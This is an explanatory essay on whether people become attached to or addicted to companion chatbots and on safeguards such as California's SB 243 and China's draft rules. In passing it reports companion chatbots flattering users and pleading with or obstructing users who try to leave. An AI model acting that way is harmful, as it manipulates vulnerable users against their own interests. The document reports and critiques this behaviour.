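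A strong reaction to losing a chatbot doesn't mean that the user was addicted to it or attached to it in the psychological sense. In a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 studies of people's involvement with robots and chatbots. The team concluded that the evidence doesn't establish attachment or addiction, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. They describe a wide range of involvement instead of a single path from fondness to disorder.

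Attachment and addiction have strict definitions. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to them when distressed, feels secure enough to explore because of the relationship, and suffers when separated. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other things, or continuing it despite real harm. A man who asks ChatGPT for reassurance every night may rely on it without meeting either definition.

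De Freitas, by contrast, argues that users of companion chatbots show all four signs of attachment. He cites interviews with 14 people who talked to Replika every day, users' grief after updates, and experiments in which a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness. He concedes that the evidence for the fourth sign, feeling secure enough to explore, is the most tentative.

The review is more convincing here, because De Freitas takes each sign of attachment from a different group of people. To show attachment, researchers would need to find all four signs in the same users, towards the same chatbot. But the review offers little reassurance. It covers only 12 studies, some of them about robots, and the team had lost the records of its original search and had to reconstruct part of the work. With so few studies, a lack of proof does not rule out that some users are attached or addicted.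 *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* takes a middle position on Replika, describing users' reactions to losing erotic role-play as similar to withdrawal but not something a clinician could diagnose.

Many users describe relief. In the review's survey of student Replika users, 90% reported moderate to high social support from the chatbot. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), Reddit users who wrote about confiding in ChatGPT credited it with practical advice and encouragement they had struggled to find elsewhere.

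For *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?*, Vecchione (2025) interviewed users who had turned to a chatbot during a panic attack at two in the morning, or because they didn't want to burden their friends. One said that using it was like shining a flashlight on their emotions, while therapy was like turning on all the lights. Participants often described the chatbot more as a place to say things without shame than as company. At least some of their comfort seems to come from the absence of another person, which fits Raveendhran and Foulk's finding that people fear judgement less from an AI. The interviews can't show whether the friends would have felt burdened.

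### Safeguards and whether they work

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. Operators must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is under 18, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders for users of any age.

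In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services that went further. They called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a human to take over when a user threatened suicide. They also barred companion services from obstructing users who wanted to leave. That ban would apply directly to a character who grabs the user's arm, whereas California's law does not cover goodbyes.

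On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI published plans to improve how ChatGPT blocks harmful content and to make emergency services easier to reach, Bloomberg Law reports. The company added parental controls the following month. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

The evidence on whether such measures work is mostly indirect. Reminders that a chatbot is an AI may prevent some confusion, but users of companion chatbots generally know that they are talking to an AI. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, an AI label did not significantly weaken the effect of flattery. A reminder to take a break might be more useful because it interrupts the conversation as a tired friend would, though a user can dismiss it with one tap.

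Changing the replies looks more promising. Chi and colleagues made GPT-5.6 more comforting and less one-sided with a two-sentence instruction to act as a therapist, and Flourish responded to 200 goodbyes without once pleading with the user to stay. These tests covered only what the chatbots wrote, so researchers still need to find out whether users of the changed versions sleep better, quarrel less or ring their friends.

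Crisis referrals are the hardest safeguard to evaluate. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many they have issued. Those counts will show whether companies are following their procedures, but not whether anybody acted on a referral. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times.
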